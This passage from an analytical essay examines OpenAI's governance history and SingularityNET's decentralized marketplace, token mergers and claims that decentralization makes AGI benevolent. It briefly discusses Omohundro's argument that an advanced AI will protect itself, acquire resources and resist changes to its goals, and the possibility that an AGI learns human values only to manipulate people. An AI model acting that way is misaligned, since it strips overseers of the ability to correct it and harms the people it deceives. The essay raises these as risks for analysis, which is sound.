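The promise would widen the narrow leads that worried Bostrom. In the earlier race-model example, with a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If the runner-up withdraws and the next team is 0.4 behind the leader, the chance falls to 20 percent, but if that team is 0.25 behind, it falls only to 50 percent. The promise therefore helps most when two laboratories are far ahead of everyone else.

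The promise also assumes that there is a front-runner and that OpenAI would recognize it. If four laboratories each expect to reach AGI at about the same time, OpenAI has no clear candidate to assist. The promise lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is close enough to AGI and has good enough values, and as a competitor OpenAI has reasons to say no. Less than seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had written that they feared an AGI dictatorship under the head of DeepMind, then the most likely front-runner, so DeepMind seems unlikely to have qualified for OpenAI's help.

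If OpenAI ever kept the promise, the result would be nearly the opposite of Altman's 2015 plan, because two of the strongest laboratories would work together on one AGI and fewer rivals would be left to restrain it. This could be safer in a fast takeoff, but only if the winner is trustworthy.

### From a non-profit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI later changed its legal form twice. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers were willing to invest billions of dollars but not to donate them.

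| Period | Legal form | Limit on investors' profits | Formal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | Non-profit | No investors | The non-profit's board |
| 2019 to 2025 | "Capped-profit" company under the non-profit | A cap that differed between investments | The non-profit's board |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation | None | The Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |

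In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to the court order. The cap on profits was meant to stop investors from keeping all the wealth that AGI might create. The cap was "north of $250 billion", and the non-profit would receive its share only after investors had reached it. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion investment and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The second limit was to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years, so the longer AGI took, the less the cap would have restrained Microsoft.

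The non-profit's board also had an emergency power to "cancel all equity if needed for safety", according to a draft reply to Musk in an October 2022 message that OpenAI has published. Few companies give anyone such a power. Using it would have wiped out the staff's savings and the investments that paid for the computers.

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Altman had told Microsoft in February 2022 that he planned to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the non-profit "from formal control". OpenAI announced such a plan in December 2024 but abandoned it in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the company completed its restructuring that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.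 The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 percent.

The Foundation is rich as a result. OpenAI called it "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But most of its wealth consists of OpenAI shares, so the Foundation would become poorer if it stopped the company from selling a dangerous model. At first, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to supervise.

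### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit, Musk sued in federal court. He argued that his donations, about $38 million by the court's count, had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached by becoming a closed, for-profit business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, he sought more than $100 billion for OpenAI's non-profit arm and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

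Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions if they found a claim late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

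Musk said he would appeal, but other claims in the case were still pending, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He requested it on May 19. When Mondaq described the case, some time after August 10, she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published in late November, mentions only that he said he would appeal. Musk's company xAI did file a notice of appeal in July, which some readers may have mistaken for an appeal in this case, but it came from a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

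The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging investors from funding rivals and of making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. In June the judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further arguments. In July she appointed a mediator. The lawsuit was first about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. It is now mostly about whether OpenAI has enough competitors, which is what its founders originally worried about with Google.

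### Both sides return to distribution

Musk had already returned to the multipolar argument. When he introduced xAI in 2023, he said he wanted to avoid a "unipolar world" in which one company dominates AI. This was a narrower aim than his 2015 goal to "empower as many people as possible". A few strong companies would satisfy it, even if their owners were the only people with real power over AGI. It also justifies a new competitor each time someone distrusts the current leader, as OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google in 2015. OpenAI argues that his lawsuit was meant to help xAI compete, which may be true but does not affect the merits of his argument.

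OpenAI also still speaks of wide distribution, but no longer as the source of safety. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) proposed first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Under this plan, somebody has to make AI safe before it spreads, and until then the public depends on the laboratories that build it.

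### Can internal governance replace outside checks?

The best argument for internal governance is speed, which matters most in a fast takeoff. A laboratory's own board can forbid a release before outsiders can judge the model or even know that it exists.

OpenAI's board has had one severe test. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that people should not simply trust him and that it was important for the board to be able to fire him. The board fired him that November, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

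Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they had disagreed. In 2023 the threat to leave was decisive, but the staff used it to protect the chief executive from the board. Many of them had a financial stake in the company's success, and Microsoft could offer them all jobs. The non-profit kept its formal power over the company, but its directors could not enforce their decision.

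This episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if an AI were dangerous. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Employees might behave differently if their directors told them that a model could kill people. But the directors would have to convince them quickly, probably with incomplete evidence, while investors and colleagues argued the opposite.

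Internal rules also restrain only the laboratory that adopts them, so even a perfect board at OpenAI could not stop a careless competitor. The people bound by the rules can often change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped the cap on profits. The non-profit kept control in 2025 at least partly because two attorneys general took an interest, which is evidence that internal governance lasts longer when outsiders can enforce it.

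Outside checks have their own weaknesses. Musk's suit failed because of a deadline, and competitors press a laboratory to hurry as well as to behave. A board that can stop a release is still worth having, but it cannot replace an outsider who can inspect the laboratory and overrule it. Brockman and Sutskever gave the reason in 2017, when they judged Musk's proposal by what it would allow him to do rather than by his stated intentions. The same standard applies to the directors who now decide what OpenAI may release.

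## How SingularityNET works

Goertzel launched SingularityNET in 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control their laboratory. It is a marketplace where anyone can buy or sell AI services, and a blockchain handles the payments. Goertzel hoped that nobody would control the network, and he wants AGI to grow out of it, or at least run on it, without belonging to any one company or country.

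### Why Goertzel founded it

One of Goertzel's reasons was ownership. SingularityNET (2019) wrote in its revised white paper that the benefits of AI should not go only to "a small set of powerful institutions". Goertzel still held this view in July 2026, when he told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that a few players controlled the data and computing power behind AI. He expected the breakthrough to come from pooling specialists and servers around the world rather than from competition.

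The other reason was that AI programs could not work together. In its original 2017 white paper, quoted in a Packt book on blockchain, SingularityNET complained that most AI tools were each made by one company for one task, with "no way to plug two tools together". That December, Goertzel told Verdict AI that one AI plays Go, another drives a car and a third checks for credit card fraud. He wanted to join such systems into something more general.

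The blockchain is there for the first purpose. The second does not need one, since companies could make their tools work together by agreeing on a technical standard, while staying as powerful as before. According to The Sociable, the founders did not think decentralized control was crucial in 2019 but expected it to become so once AI was more powerful. By then, the people who built and used the technology would already be in charge of it.

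The network also continued Goertzel's earlier work. The blockchain project directory Built on Cardano lists the OpenCog Foundation among the founders of the SingularityNET Foundation, along with the robot maker Hanson Robotics and the blockchain consultancy Vulpem. Unlike the volunteer-run version of OpenCog that Goertzel and Pitt had considered in 2012, SingularityNET connects many different AIs and pays the people who run them. Payment makes the plan more realistic, since running AI is expensive and volunteers have little reason to keep doing it.

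But the new plan gave up part of the old idea of openness. SingularityNET publishes the code of its contracts and connecting software, but a provider can keep its model secret and sell only the answers. The plan may weaken a monopoly by giving small providers a place to sell. However, Goertzel and Pitt had wanted outsiders to search AIs for flaws, and they cannot search a secret model.

### One purchase, step by step

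Suppose a customer wants 40 documents translated, and a provider charges 0.05 FET for each. FET is the token that the network now uses for payment. The purchase goes through six steps:

1. **Registration.** The provider runs its translation model on its own servers and lists the service in the registry, a smart contract that records who offers what. It also runs a program called the daemon, which stands between the model and the customers.
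2. **Search.** The customer finds the service on the marketplace website, or a program looks it up in the registry.
3. **Deposit.** The customer puts 10 FET into the Multi-Party Escrow, a smart contract that holds tokens for many customers at once. Then the customer opens a payment channel to this provider, which sets aside, say, 5 of the 10 FET until an expiry date.
4. **Work.** With each document, the customer sends a digitally signed promise that covers the total owed so far: 0.05 FET with the first document, 0.10 with the second and 2.00 with the last. The daemon checks the signature and the amount, passes the document to the model and returns the translation.
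5. **Collection.** The provider submits only the last promise to the escrow contract and receives 2 FET. If the provider never collects, the customer can take back the whole 5 FET after the expiry date.
6. **Reputation.** The customer's experience feeds into the provider's record, which later customers can consult.

The channel exists because Ethereum, the blockchain on which SingularityNET started, charges a fee for every transaction, and that fee can easily exceed the price of one translation. With a channel, the two parties need only a few transactions for all 40 documents. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives lower fees as the reason SingularityNET adopted the method.

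The arrangement also limits how much either side can lose. The customer pays for each translation before seeing it, but can stop after the first bad one and lose only 0.05 FET. The provider has a signed promise of payment for everything it delivers and only has to collect before the channel expires. This works well for cheap, repeated jobs, but it offers less protection on a single expensive job, because the customer pays in full before seeing the work.

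The escrow contract checks signatures and amounts, but not whether a translation is good. The customer also doesn't know which model did the work, because the AI runs on the provider's machines and not on the blockchain. A provider could advertise a large model and quietly use a cheaper one. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of attempts to combine the two technologies, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call the missing guarantee "computational integrity" and describe two main ways to provide it: special hardware that protects a program from tampering, and cryptographic proofs that a given program produced a given output.

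Without such a guarantee, customers depend on reputation. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of the best-known projects of this kind, lists reputation tracking as one of the blockchain's three functions on SingularityNET, along with finding services and paying for them. According to SoftwareOne's vendor page, *SingularityNET*, the platform tracks successful calls. A count of successful calls shows that a service responds, but not that its answers are right. A provider could also inflate the count by buying from itself under other names. For a thousand purchases at 0.05 FET, it would pay 50 FET and collect the same 50 FET from the escrow, losing only the blockchain fees.

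### Services that hire other services

People can request tasks on the network, and so can any AI agent, meaning a program that acts on its own. Simone Giacomelli, a co-founder, explained to The Innovator (2017) that smart contracts let agents exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically.

For example, someone pays a service 1 FET for a Spanish summary of a Portuguese video. The service cannot do this alone, so it pays other services 0.30 FET for a transcript, 0.20 for a translation and 0.10 for a summary, and keeps 0.40. If another transcriber does equally good work for 0.15 FET, the service can switch and earn more. A competitor may notice the profit and offer the whole job for 0.80 FET. Competition then rewards both better tools and better ways of combining them.

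The founders expected general intelligence to come from this trade. The 2017 white paper proposed networking AI tools "to form a coordinated Artificial General Intelligence", and Bitcoin Magazine reported that the team believed the AIs could learn from one another. SingularityNET's *Technology Platform* still describes a long-term vision in which AI tools assemble themselves until AGI emerges.

The idea is similar to how a company works. The employees of an aircraft maker can together build an airliner that none of them could build alone, because each does one part and someone coordinates the work. On SingularityNET, the market is supposed to find the coordinators. Each service stays narrow, but the network can do more every time somebody adds a service or finds a profitable way to combine services.

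The comparison overlooks that every employee already has general intelligence. An engineer who gets a part that doesn't fit will notice, ask why and suggest a change. In the video example, the first service has to work out which steps an unfamiliar job needs and what to do if one of them fails, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. A market can reward good coordinators, but that does not explain how anyone would build one. The theory is also hard to test because it does not specify how many services or trades would be enough. If AGI does not emerge from a small network, the theory's supporters can say that the network must grow.

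AI has since developed differently from what the founders expected. A single large language model can translate, summarize, answer questions and write programs, so customers have less need to combine narrow tools. But such models can also break a job into steps and call other programs to do them, which gives the network a kind of coordinator it lacked in 2017. If one of these models arranged the work on SingularityNET, most of the general ability would come from that model rather than from trade on the network.

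Services also need precise descriptions before they can buy from one another without human help. A person can start with a listing that says "transcribes speech", then try the service and read the instructions, but a program needs a specification of the languages and file formats the service accepts, what it returns, how long it takes and its price. AI-DSL is SingularityNET's formal language for such descriptions, and it was still in development when the 2024 review appeared. In July 2026 API Evangelist, a site that profiles the interfaces companies offer to programmers, found little machine-readable documentation for SingularityNET. So although services can pay one another today, a human programmer probably has to choose the supplier and write the connection first.

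### Hyperon, the intended AGI

Besides emergence, Goertzel has relied on OpenCog, which was part of SingularityNET's plans from the beginning. The 2019 white paper lists an OpenCog dialogue engine, face recognition, gaze tracking and speech recognition among the services under development for social robots. That year, the team planned to give OpenCog and Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics, a model of the thoughts and feelings of the person they were talking to, which it saw as a step toward a robot that could express "unconditional love".

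OpenCog Hyperon is the new version of that software and the system that is supposed to become an AGI. Its central component is the Atomspace, a shared memory that stores knowledge as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. For example, "Ana sold the car to Luis in May" could be a single link joining two people, a car and a month. Programs written in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, work on this memory and are also stored in it, so they can examine and rewrite themselves and other programs.

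The shared memory lets different kinds of AI work on the same problem. A neural network might look at a photograph and record that it probably shows a dog. A logic system could then combine that entry with what the Atomspace already holds about dogs, and an evolutionary method could try many small programs and keep those that make the best predictions. OpenCog Hyperon is open-source software, so outsiders can check this part of the plan, as Goertzel and Pitt wanted.

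Goertzel and his colleagues defended the design in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), arguing that human-level intelligence has many interdependent dimensions and that "simplistic cognitive architectures" will not achieve it. They counted the language models of the time, and any system centered on them, among these architectures. Hyperon is supposed to reach human-level intelligence by both learning on its own and being taught by people, as in the earlier plans for OpenCog.

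The evidence for this claim is thin so far. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and Hyperon has not shown anything close to human-level ability. Goertzel described it to SecurityBrief Asia as a place for developers "to experiment and collaborate" on the way to AGI. He is still optimistic. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate Shapira published in 2026, he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029. Hyperon can be valuable as a research framework without being close to AGI, but the forecast depends on progress it has yet to make.

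Hyperon also changes the network's purpose. If AGI emerges from trade, nobody designs it and no single group can claim it. If Hyperon becomes an AGI, one project will have designed it, with the network supplying computers, customers and specialist services it can pay for. The second plan is easier to understand and work on, but its result depends much more on a small group. According to Ben Goertzel's website, he leads both the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation. Anyone may copy Hyperon's code and develop it differently, though a copy without the original team would probably fall behind.

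SingularityNET and its partners intend to connect the two more closely through their own blockchain, ASI:Chain. IT Brief UK reported that MeTTa is to be the chain's main language for smart contracts, so the same language would describe an AI's reasoning and the agreements it makes. The chain is also meant to record who made each change, when and why.

### From AGI to AGIX to FET

SingularityNET first sold its token in December 2017 and reported raising about $36 million in roughly a minute. It named the token AGI, so in its older documents "AGI" can mean either the token or artificial general intelligence. In 2021 it renamed the token AGIX and allowed the supply to grow from one billion tokens to two billion.

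*AGIX digital asset info*, from the Korean exchange Coinone, reported that about 1.3 billion tokens existed in mid-2023. SingularityNET issued 1.5 percent fewer new tokens each month than the month before. Half of the allocation went to the SingularityNET Foundation and 30 percent to Deep Funding, a program that pays for AI projects chosen by a vote of token holders. The allocation includes nothing for the buyers of 2017, so it probably covers only the second billion tokens. In that case the Foundation was due to receive about 500 million tokens, a quarter of the final supply. This would be a large share for one organization in a network whose token holders vote on its decisions, although the Foundation may spend its tokens and does not have to vote with them.

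In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other projects in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Fetch.ai builds software agents that negotiate and trade for their owners, and Ocean Protocol runs a marketplace for data. Together the three could, in theory, offer agents, AI services and training data. They also agreed to replace their three tokens with one. According to The Weal's *FET and AI Tokens Finalize Merger Into Super-Token Ecosystem* (2026), the exchange began on July 1, 2024 and was completed on July 15, about a month later than planned. One AGIX, SingularityNET's token, became 0.433350 FET, and one OCEAN became 0.433226 FET. The Grid, a directory of blockchain projects, lists the same rate for AGIX and says holders can still convert.

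The plan was for FET to become a new token called ASI, and The Weal also reported that it had. But Mafrur found the alliance's token still trading as FET in April 2025, and Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* still calls it FET. FET was Fetch.ai's token before the merger, so SingularityNET in effect gave up its own token for a partner's.

According to Blockworks, any FET holder can propose a change to the network by paying a deposit, but only those who have staked their tokens can vote on it. A proposal passes if more than half of the votes are in favor and less than a third are vetoes. When Fetch.ai's blockchain had an upgrade in 2025, only people who had staked FET on that blockchain could vote on it. Someone who holds FET just to buy translations on SingularityNET can't vote on such changes. Blockworks also found no public evidence that holders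 have a right to any of the revenue.

CUDOS, a smaller project that rents out computing power, joined the alliance after votes in September 2024. The Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and left on October 9, 2025, about fifteen months after the tokens merged. In September 2026, the remaining members were Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The projects had wanted shared rules to replace a central authority, but a lawsuit between parties linked to Fetch.ai and parties linked to Ocean was then pending in a federal court in New York. Blockworks notes that the case leaves it unclear how much authority the alliance's governing council has over the individual blockchains.

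### What works and who uses it

The marketplace opened as a test version on February 28, 2019, as The Sociable reported that day. The software for registering services and paying for them works. Most of what would turn the marketplace into an AGI is unfinished:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry, escrow and daemon | In operation, with payment in FET |
| Marketplace website | In operation since 2019, but SingularityNET still called it a beta in 2024 |
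| Payments between services | Possible, but nobody has published how often they happen |
| AI-DSL | In development |
| Hyperon | Available for research and experiments |
| ASI:Chain, ASI:Cloud and ASI:Create | A blockchain, a rental service for graphics processors and a launch site for agents, all still being built |
| Self-governing network | Planned, with the Foundation still managing daily affairs |

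The entry for the three ASI products is based on *SingularityNET*, a profile by Alchemy, which makes tools for blockchain developers. On its website, the ASI Alliance says the same blockchain already powers its projects "end-to-end". Such pages need careful reading, because projects that sell tokens have a reason to describe their plans as finished products.

SingularityNET's white paper describes a plan for the network to become a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative", with the Foundation supervising only at first. NuNet, a related project that pools spare computing power, also puts off democratic governance until the network has matured. Deep Funding is the part of this plan that is furthest along. According to the ASI Alliance, developers submit proposals, token holders vote on them, and the winners receive FET as they reach agreed milestones.

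Nobody independent seems to have counted SingularityNET's customers, paid calls or revenue. The network's payments are on public record, but payment channels hide individual calls. The 40 translations in the earlier example would appear on the blockchain as a single collection of 2 FET. An outsider could still add up everything providers have collected from the escrow contract. The total would be an upper limit on real sales, since providers may have bought from themselves.

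The remaining evidence is indirect. Developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, can star projects they want to follow. SingularityNET's GitHub page showed 46 stars for the daemon in November 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 52 in March 2026. The code had changed on March 1, so somebody was still maintaining it. Providers can run the daemon without starring it, but this is a small following for the program that connects services to the network.

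Mafrur judged that adoption was gradual but growing steadily. Two of his main examples are Rejuve, which uses AI to study aging, and NuNet. Goertzel is Rejuve's chief scientist, and both projects have close ties to SingularityNET, so they are weak evidence of demand from outsiders. Allen and colleagues looked at the whole field in August 2026 and concluded that decentralized infrastructure and governance had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community".

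The token's price doesn't measure usage, because it can rise without anyone buying more services. Mafrur cites research that found AI tokens rose beyond normal market movements after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, with these extra gains peaking at more than 41 percent within two weeks. ChatGPT did not run on any of these networks, and investors were betting on AI in general.

Mafrur also argued that many AI-token projects copy the structure of ordinary AI companies and just add token payments and voting. This is partly true of SingularityNET, where a customer sends a request to somebody's server and pays for the answer, as OpenAI's customers do. But many sellers can use the same registry and payment system, so a provider does not depend on one company's permission to sell. This could be an advantage for a small developer, but only if enough customers come to the marketplace.

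## Does decentralization make AGI benevolent?

SingularityNET's founders have promised small developers a place to sell software, and they also hope that an AGI developed on an open network will be good to people. In its 2019 white paper, SingularityNET set a goal of making the technology "benevolent by human standards" and promised a design that would reward "beneficial players". In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) described the system they wanted to replace, in which a few giant corporations dominated AI and looked after their own stakeholders, smaller businesses could not afford to develop the AI they needed, and independent developers lacked visibility and income.

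This argument for decentralization is mainly about who profits from AI. An AGI could spread its profits fairly and still have goals that harm people, so the claim that decentralization makes AGI benevolent needs separate support.

Goertzel's later events focused on the claim about AGI itself. Angelica and a co-writer reported in Mindplex, a magazine that SingularityNET spun off, that the organizers of a summit in Panama City adopted the term "beneficial general intelligence", or BGI, because they thought the meeting might change the worldwide discussion. The participants at BGI 2025, held in Istanbul that October, had different backgrounds but all wanted advanced AI to benefit people everywhere, according to Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025). When token holders approved the 2024 merger with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, Goertzel said in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Merger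 Approved* that the partners had always wanted to introduce beneficial AGI in an "open, democratic, and decentralized manner".

The boldest wording is in SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a 2024 plan for moving power from the SingularityNET Foundation to the community. An elected Supervisory Council wrote it with a few helpers, including a Foundation employee, and reported the network's belief that beneficial AGI is "necessarily decentralized". Taken literally, this means that no centralized AGI can be beneficial, but not that every decentralized AGI will be. The council did not think decentralization was enough. It wrote that neither open-source code nor a decentralized blockchain could substitute for including everyone, since AGI will affect everyone.

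A more modest claim is that decentralization makes a benevolent AGI more likely. The argument for this, pieced together from these texts and Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 paper, has four premises. The first is that an AGI gets its values from the tasks it does and the people who teach it. The second is that an open market brings it more varied tasks and people than a corporation would. The third is that votes, and funds reserved for good causes, correct the market where it goes wrong. The fourth is that AGI arises on this network first.

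### Learning people's values without sharing them

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to teach ethics to an AGI in stages and to connect it closely with humanity at large. Goertzel had earlier summed up the values a Friendly AI should promote as "Joy, Growth and Freedom", for individuals and for everyone together.

A system can learn what people value without coming to value it too. A good con artist, for example, knows what his victims love and fear. Contact with many kinds of people would give an AGI a better understanding of humanity, which it could use to help people or to manipulate them.

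Omohundro's argument suggests that later teaching may not matter much. As Goertzel and Pitt summarize it, almost any advanced AI will try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing. If he is right, an AGI will hold on to whatever goals it has when it becomes able to defend them, and people who join the network after that can teach it facts but can't change those goals.

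Hyperon's small group of developers would shape it before that point. SingularityNET's council reported in 2024 that the rest of the organization had no input into core development and that the Foundation's strategy centered on Goertzel's ideas about AGI.

Goertzel and Pitt would reply that they never promised a guarantee, and that slow early growth gives people time to teach the system. The council thought central development suited such a young organization and advised against changing it yet. Both answers are reasonable, but together they depend on the AGI remaining teachable until the community takes over.

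Goertzel and Pitt also mention two researchers with opposing views on the values of very intelligent machines. Hugo de Garis thought there was almost no chance that a vastly superhuman mind would care about people. Mark Waser thought greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation, and cited evolution, human history and the economic benefits of working together. Decentralization would not be enough if de Garis is right and would be unnecessary if Waser is right, so it can make a difference only if an AGI's values depend on how people raise it.

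### What buyers teach

SingularityNET's community was less varied than the argument requires. According to SingularityNET's council, members tended to recruit people like themselves, and anyone who wasn't fluent in English missed most of the shared knowledge. Many developers with grants from Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant program, never used the network's tools, and most took their projects elsewhere afterward. A company with a popular chatbot probably hears from a wider range of people than SingularityNET did.

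A supporter can answer that the number of users doesn't matter, because a corporation decides alone what its AI learns from them. The best argument for an open marketplace as a source of variety is that anyone can offer a service no corporation would bother to build, such as a translator for a language with few speakers. But people can offer harmful services just as easily. The council noted that nobody had to satisfy an ethics committee or prove that a service was safe before selling it.

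Variety also does not stop a market from rewarding whatever buyers will pay for. An example from Goertzel and Pitt illustrates this, though they used it for another purpose. Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians, but he deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. Yudkowsky had proposed basing an AI's goals on the values people would share at their best, so Bob's aspiration would count and his urge would not. Goertzel preferred a compact set of values close to those that humanity holds collectively, which would leave out killing Martians because few people want it. In a market, if Bob buys a weapon, the seller earns money regardless of what Bob aspires to or what the Martians want.

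Goertzel and Pitt later called their own proposal "coherent blended volition". It combines the essential parts of different people's values into a whole, and it works only if each party agrees that the blend includes enough of what matters to them. A sale requires agreement only between the buyer and the seller, even when it harms other people.

### Funds for good causes

SingularityNET's designers expected this problem. To address it, they planned to reserve a share of the tokens as "benefit tokens" and give voters monthly "benefit votes," according to the directory Built on Cardano. Voters would use these votes to nominate and approve tasks that help some part of society, such as research into curing a disease. Capable AI agents could then take on the approved tasks.

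This could pay for useful work that no single customer would buy, but it would not remove harmful work. If benefit tasks made up a tenth of the network's activity, ordinary buyers would still choose the other nine-tenths, and an AGI that learned from its tasks would learn mostly from those.

Deep Funding is the closest existing version of this plan, but the council wrote that spending on development and infrastructure kept growing while "almost nothing" went to ethics and safety. The Foundation was drafting a framework for managing risk, but the council said it had no practical influence yet. The council also complained that nobody was asking what "beneficial" meant, or beneficial for whom.

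### Who gets to vote

Voting is the other means of correction. The 2019 plan gave each token one vote. Token holders would decide minor changes by simple majority in the first two years and major changes by simple majority in the next two. From the fifth year, major changes would need 65 percent. In the white paper's scheme, as Built on Cardano describes it, only people with a high enough reputation could vote, and the Foundation still had to approve the result.

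Under a one-token, one-vote rule, rich holders have more say, and low turnout increases their advantage. Suppose one holder owns a quarter of all tokens, about the share of AGIX that the Foundation was probably due to receive. If that holder votes every token and only 15 percent of the remaining tokens are voted, the large holder casts about 69 percent of the votes, enough to pass a major change alone. A reputation requirement does not prevent this, because it sets a minimum standard for voters without limiting how many votes each one has.

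The limited evidence on turnout is discouraging. Fewer than 100 people voted in the election of the Supervisory Council, whose members later wrote that they "had no idea why the voters had voted" for them. More people may have voted on the merger, which affected the value of everyone's tokens.

The merger vote also shows how much power lies with whoever writes the question. The Foundation negotiated the deal in private, announced it and then asked token holders to say yes or no. It planned to publish the new alliance's constitution only after the result. At the time, only the Foundation could call a vote, and it decided which tokens counted. It also held the wallets of the programs that were supposed to be independent of it, so those programs could not vote with the tokens set aside for them. The council publicly disagreed with the Foundation, but the holders approved the merger, as CoinGape's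 *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reported.

According to CoinGape, Fetch.ai's vote was 99.8 percent in favor, and the company called it its largest by participation. The percentage is a share of tokens, so it doesn't measure how many people took part. It is also hard to interpret because holders who disliked the plan could have sold their tokens.

The merger did not give token holders much more control. The Alliance planned a council with two members from each of the three organizations, and major decisions would need the consent of both the council and the token holders. *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, the founding press release, named Goertzel and three executives of the partner projects as the Alliance's leaders. Each foundation kept its own governance, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws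 from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. On Fetch.ai's blockchain, the operators who process transactions have more influence than ordinary holders, who can lend their stake to the operators. Blockworks found no public evidence that holders can direct the legal entities behind the projects, so a foundation might be free to ignore the holders.

SingularityNET responds that the transfer of power is gradual and unfinished. The Foundation supported the council's work and let it publish severe criticism, which few companies would do. Yet the authors wondered how their dissent would affect their chances of holding positions in the network again.

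Token holders can restrain a foundation if they control its money. Cardano is a blockchain with a shared treasury, and its holders vote through delegates to approve spending. In 2026 the Cardano Foundation asked for about $2 million for its annual summit and got 65.21 percent of the vote, just short of the required 66.67. Protos' *Cardano holders cancel own summit after rejecting $2M funding request* reported that the foundation canceled the event and said it respected the decision. SingularityNET's holders had no such control in 2024. But the result on Cardano still depended on wealth. The yes side had 2.76 billion of Cardano's tokens and would have won if about 62 million tokens, worth about $14 million, had switched to its side.

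### Arriving first

If a corporation builds AGI first and takeoff is fast, the values of SingularityNET's AGI will hardly matter. If takeoff is slow, SingularityNET's AGI could still be useful as one of several, but then the claim is only that decentralization would make that one benevolent.

The corporations have far more money. OpenAI's founders expected to need billions of dollars a year, whereas Fetch.ai spends $10 million a year on projects that use its software, according to Blockworks. At March 2024 prices, the Alliance's expected token supply was worth about $7.6 billion, but the Alliance could not spend that sum because other people owned much of it. SingularityNET's council also warned that workers paid in tokens usually sell them immediately, which pushes the price down.

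The network replies that Hyperon works differently. SoCal Linux Expo's speaker biography *Ben Goertzel* describes Hyperon as the largest AGI project outside the big technology companies and the largest that does not rely solely on deep neural networks. If neural networks stop improving before they reach AGI, the corporations' extra money may not be enough to keep them ahead, and an unusual design could overtake them. This is possible, but Hyperon's developers have not yet produced strong evidence for it.

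At a 2025 conference in Toronto, Goertzel told Cointelegraph (*‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*) that his side would probably be able to launch an AGI within one to three years, although he has since given 2029 as his forecast. Either date creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because the council wanted the community to gain control of the core systems before AGI emerged. If Goertzel is right, the community has only a few years to do so, and faster progress on his part would leave it even less time.

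### A harmful service that makes money

Suppose a provider on SingularityNET sells a program that studies problem gamblers and writes each of them a message designed to bring them back to an online casino. This is legal where the provider lives. The casinos spend 100,000 FET a month on it, and the demand raises FET's price. Someone proposes a ban, but token holders with 70 percent of the votes want to keep the service.

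Reputation does not help, because the casinos are the customers and they are satisfied. The gamblers never bought anything on the network, so they cannot leave a bad review.

The example assumes that voting fails, and it would fail even if support for a ban grew a lot. If a ban counts as a major change, it needs 65 percent of the votes, so 60 percent would not be enough. The holders also profit from the service while other people bear the harm, so asking more of them to vote may not change the result.

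The Foundation could probably remove the program from its marketplace website and refuse it any grants. But the provider runs the program on its own servers, and the contracts that list services and handle payments would keep working, so casinos that already know the service could go on buying it. If somebody managed to shut the provider out, the provider could copy the open-source code and start again elsewhere. Goertzel and Pitt had conceded this risk for open AGI projects in general.

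A network that no operator can switch off also protects useful services, such as a translator of banned news that a government wants to silence. Supporters could add that a corporation's shareholders might keep the same product for the same reason, and that the gamblers' friends could use benefit votes to fund a program that blocks the messages. These points are fair, and they show that the network may be no worse than a corporation in this case, but the founders promised something better.

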